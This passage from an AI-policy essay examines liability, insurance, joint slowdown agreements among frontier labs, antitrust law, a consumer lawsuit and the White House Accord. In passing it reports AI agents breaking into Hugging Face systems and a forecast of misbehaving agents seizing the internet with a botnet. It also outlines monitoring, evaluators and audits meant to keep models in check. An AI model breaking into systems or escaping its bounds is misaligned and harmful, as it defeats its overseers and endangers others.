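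People who favour liability argue that it makes developers pay for harm that others would otherwise bear, without requiring a regulator to know in advance which precautions work. The best evidence for this view is Character.AI's restrictions on minors and OpenAI's parental controls. In both cases the companies knew who was being harmed and could reduce the harm without giving up the product. Lawsuits do much less to prevent a disaster that has never happened, because nobody can sue over it yet.

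Critics reply that big companies can absorb the cost and small ones can't. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI tool for legal research, fits their argument. Thomson Reuters, which owns a competing service, sued it for copyright infringement in 2020. Ross announced its closure within the year and said the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. More than four years later, a judge ruled against Ross on the main copyright question, so the claim had merit, but the cost of the lawsuit had already put the company out of business. Anthropic, by contrast, had just raised $13 billion when it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit brought by authors.

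Large companies may benefit if their competitors take on the same duties they have accepted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger protections for children in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The terms did not bind its competitors, and Levy reports that Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures. Meta may have wanted to protect more children, to avoid losing teenagers to less careful apps, or to impose costs that smaller companies would find harder to bear. OpenAI may have similar motives for calling for industry-wide rules. Such rules would also reduce the pressure to cut safeguards.

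Incumbents' size also makes them more attractive targets for lawsuits. The eight states sued the company that, by their own account, has nearly half the American chatbot market, and lawyers working on contingency have little reason to sue a start-up with no money. Liability therefore puts the most pressure on companies that can afford to pay damages but are small enough for the amount to matter, while the poorest companies may escape it altogether.

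Compulsory insurance would close part of that gap. In the hypothetical example, an insurer would charge the company with $30 million at least $20 million to cover an early release. The company would then wait, because the release would bring in only $5 million. The insurance requirement would also push some small companies out of the market, including some whose products were worth more to customers than the harm they risked.

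## Agreements to slow down and the antitrust objection

An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that keep going, so several executives now want their companies to slow down together. US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may forbid this.

Public appeals have achieved little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

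### What an agreement needs

An agreement can restrain rivals only if it has a limit that outsiders can measure, a way to check compliance, a penalty for breaking it, and enough participants.

A promise to develop AI "responsibly" restrains nobody, because people will disagree about whether a company has broken it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing by when companies develop AI above a specified level of capability. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. If an agreement stretched that to eight months, the tasks would become 2.8 times as long in a year instead of eight times. But a company can't be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it, and a test may miss some of what the model can do. Computing power is easier to measure in advance, but it predicts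 danger less well. If better methods doubled what a company got from each chip every year, a company under a fixed limit on computing power could still get eight times as much from it after three years.

Inspectors need to see unreleased models as well as products, because a company can build a secret lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The expected penalty for cheating also has to exceed the gain. If a company would gain $5 billion by breaking a limit, and inspectors would catch it half the time, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion. Where no authority can impose a fine, the penalty might be that rivals return to full speed.

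Anthropic has written that a pause would need well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" to take part, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A lab that doesn't join matters more the closer it is to the leaders. If the leaders stopped for six months, a lab four months behind would end up two months ahead, but a lab two years behind would still be behind. The AI Futures Project argues that limits in the United States alone would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from.

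### Amodei's proposal

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) made a fuller proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, though Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly. He also worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), but he gave no calculation for that forecast.

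Amodei does not want training to stop. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the lab trains models as well as the finished models.
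- **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it offered its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Evaluators make cheating easier to detect, but their presence does not slow a company down.

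Altman agreed within about a day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." The quick replies are some evidence for Amodei's view that one company's good practice can spread to others. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than delaying a model, so little can be inferred from the replies about whether these companies would accept a limit on speed.

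Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not trust the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from an agreement that preserves everyone's position. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR can embarrass a company but cannot fine it.

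Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved closer to Karpf's position in November by outlining a law. It would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its successors without people), and the overall pace of frontier development. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that assumption is wrong, slowing down may not be enough.

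### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons.

A joint slowdown could count as a limit on output. If four carmakers agreed to hold back better engines for a year, their customers would pay the same for worse cars. Subscribers to AI services could likewise pay the same for models that would otherwise have improved.

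Felstead shows how the legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Under a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work. A formal agreement to pause together carries the greatest risk.

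The features that make a slowdown agreement effective would also help a claimant prove that it exists. A written limit shows what the companies agreed to, inspections and penalties show that they intended to comply, and the list of participants shows who should pay damages.

Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for customers. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient toward AI companies because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never dealt with them.

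*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) also leaves some room for agreements between rivals, although Felstead quotes it for the rule that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because college sport cannot exist unless rivals agree on some things. It still ruled against the NCAA, the colleges' sports association, over its limits on televised football. AI labs would find it harder to argue that they need to agree, since each can sell a model without agreeing on anything with the others.

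A lab that lost in court would owe three times the damage it caused. A friendly administration could not remove the risk of a lawsuit, because customers and state attorneys general can also sue. Constantin reports that the EU abolished individual exemptions from competition law in 2004, and that its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards.

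### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies broke section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want to represent other customers and are asking for triple damages and an injunction. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions, but they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

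In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that the claimants rely on public statements and press coverage, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, Altman's reply as the acceptance, and a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as the confirmation. Lehane said that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

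Amodei wrote that rivals would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The claimants cite Amodei's statement to argue that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's to argue that they went ahead anyway. A company that publicly asks whether it may cooperate with its rivals therefore risks having the question used against it.

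Nobody appears to have reported the companies' formal defences, or any ruling, by early December. Their most obvious defence is that they never agreed to slow down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that claimants need facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour, because companies may act alike for separate reasons. Altman's clearest promise was to admit evaluators, which does not limit what OpenAI sells. He supported pacing without giving a date, amount or condition. Lehane's statement helps the claimants more, because it describes contact between rivals, but it does not show that they agreed on a slower pace.

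The companies could also argue that the claimants suffered no loss. The claimants would need to show that an agreement left them with worse models than they would otherwise have had. OpenAI had its own security reason for pausing training after the break-in at Hugging Face, and it launched Astra around the time of Amodei's essay.

Even a weak case could discourage cooperation. If the judge lets it go ahead, discovery may require the companies to hand over their messages about pacing. While the case is pending, their lawyers would have good reason to advise them to say less to one another, including about dangerous faults.

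### An exemption, guidance or a law

Amodei asked the US government to permit certain safety conversations between competitors, whether or not it takes part in them. The argument for such a waiver is that labs may otherwise avoid even harmless cooperation, while models of AI races suggest that a common rule could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But a waiver for conversations would not legalise everything in his second step. An agreement between two labs to release models half as often restricts output, unlike a warning from one lab to another about a fault.

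In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. A hypothetical example shows why the companies' motives matter. Suppose four labs each spend $20 billion a year on improving their models, mostly to win customers from one another. If they all halve that spending, and prices and market shares stay the same, together they save $40 billion a year, while their customers lose improvements worth $60 billion. The slowdown then costs society $20 billion a year, which is worth paying if it lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. But the labs would gain from the deal even if it did nothing for safety. Their willingness to sign is therefore not evidence that it would make anyone safer, which is a good reason for someone else to set the limit.

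An antitrust exemption would protect incumbents most if it let them set industry-wide standards that were expensive to meet. A slowdown that bound only the leaders would weaken their position, because smaller companies could catch up.

Regulators could offer guidance instead. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into guidelines for collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when courts should judge a pause by the rule of reason. Guidance would help with ordinary safety work, such as sharing test methods, but less with a joint slowdown, because it does not bind courts or stop customers from suing. The claimants in *Buist* could have filed the same case under more permissive guidelines.

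A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a specified capability level would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Amodei's November outline moves toward such a law, although a company that helps write a law can shape it to suit itself.

### The White House Accord

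On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Under the accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

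The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
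| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

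Neither the accord nor Amodei's proposal yet has all four things that an agreement needs:

| | White House Accord | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable limit | None on speed or capability | A speed limit, if Congress passes one |
| Verification | An auditor that the company hires | Evaluators working inside the company |
| Cost of breaking it | No penalty | Bad publicity; any fine would need a law |
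| Participants | Six American companies | Labs in democracies, then other countries |

The accord's main gap is that it sets no limit on speed. An auditor could confirm that all of a company's controls work while the company doubles its speed. The company also pays the auditor, which may hesitate to report bad news for fear of losing a client. Still, an audit could catch a company that neglects controls it has promised, which would be useful even if no rival slowed down first.

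Even without a formal penalty, executives may reasonably expect trouble if they ignore an accord that the president signed. His administration has already used an export order to pull one company's models off the market and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. But the threat depends on what the president wants, and he has asked the companies to press ahead, so it gives them little reason to slow down.

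The president's signature does not protect the companies' regular meetings from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had known of their price-fixing and tacitly approved it. Because hiring auditors does not restrict output, the accord carries much less antitrust risk than a pacing agreement, but it also does much less to restrain a race.

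The signatories accepted that turning the accord's measures into law might eventually make sense. If Congress did so and added a speed limit, the auditors due by the end of December could help enforce it, provided they had access to the companies' unreleased models.
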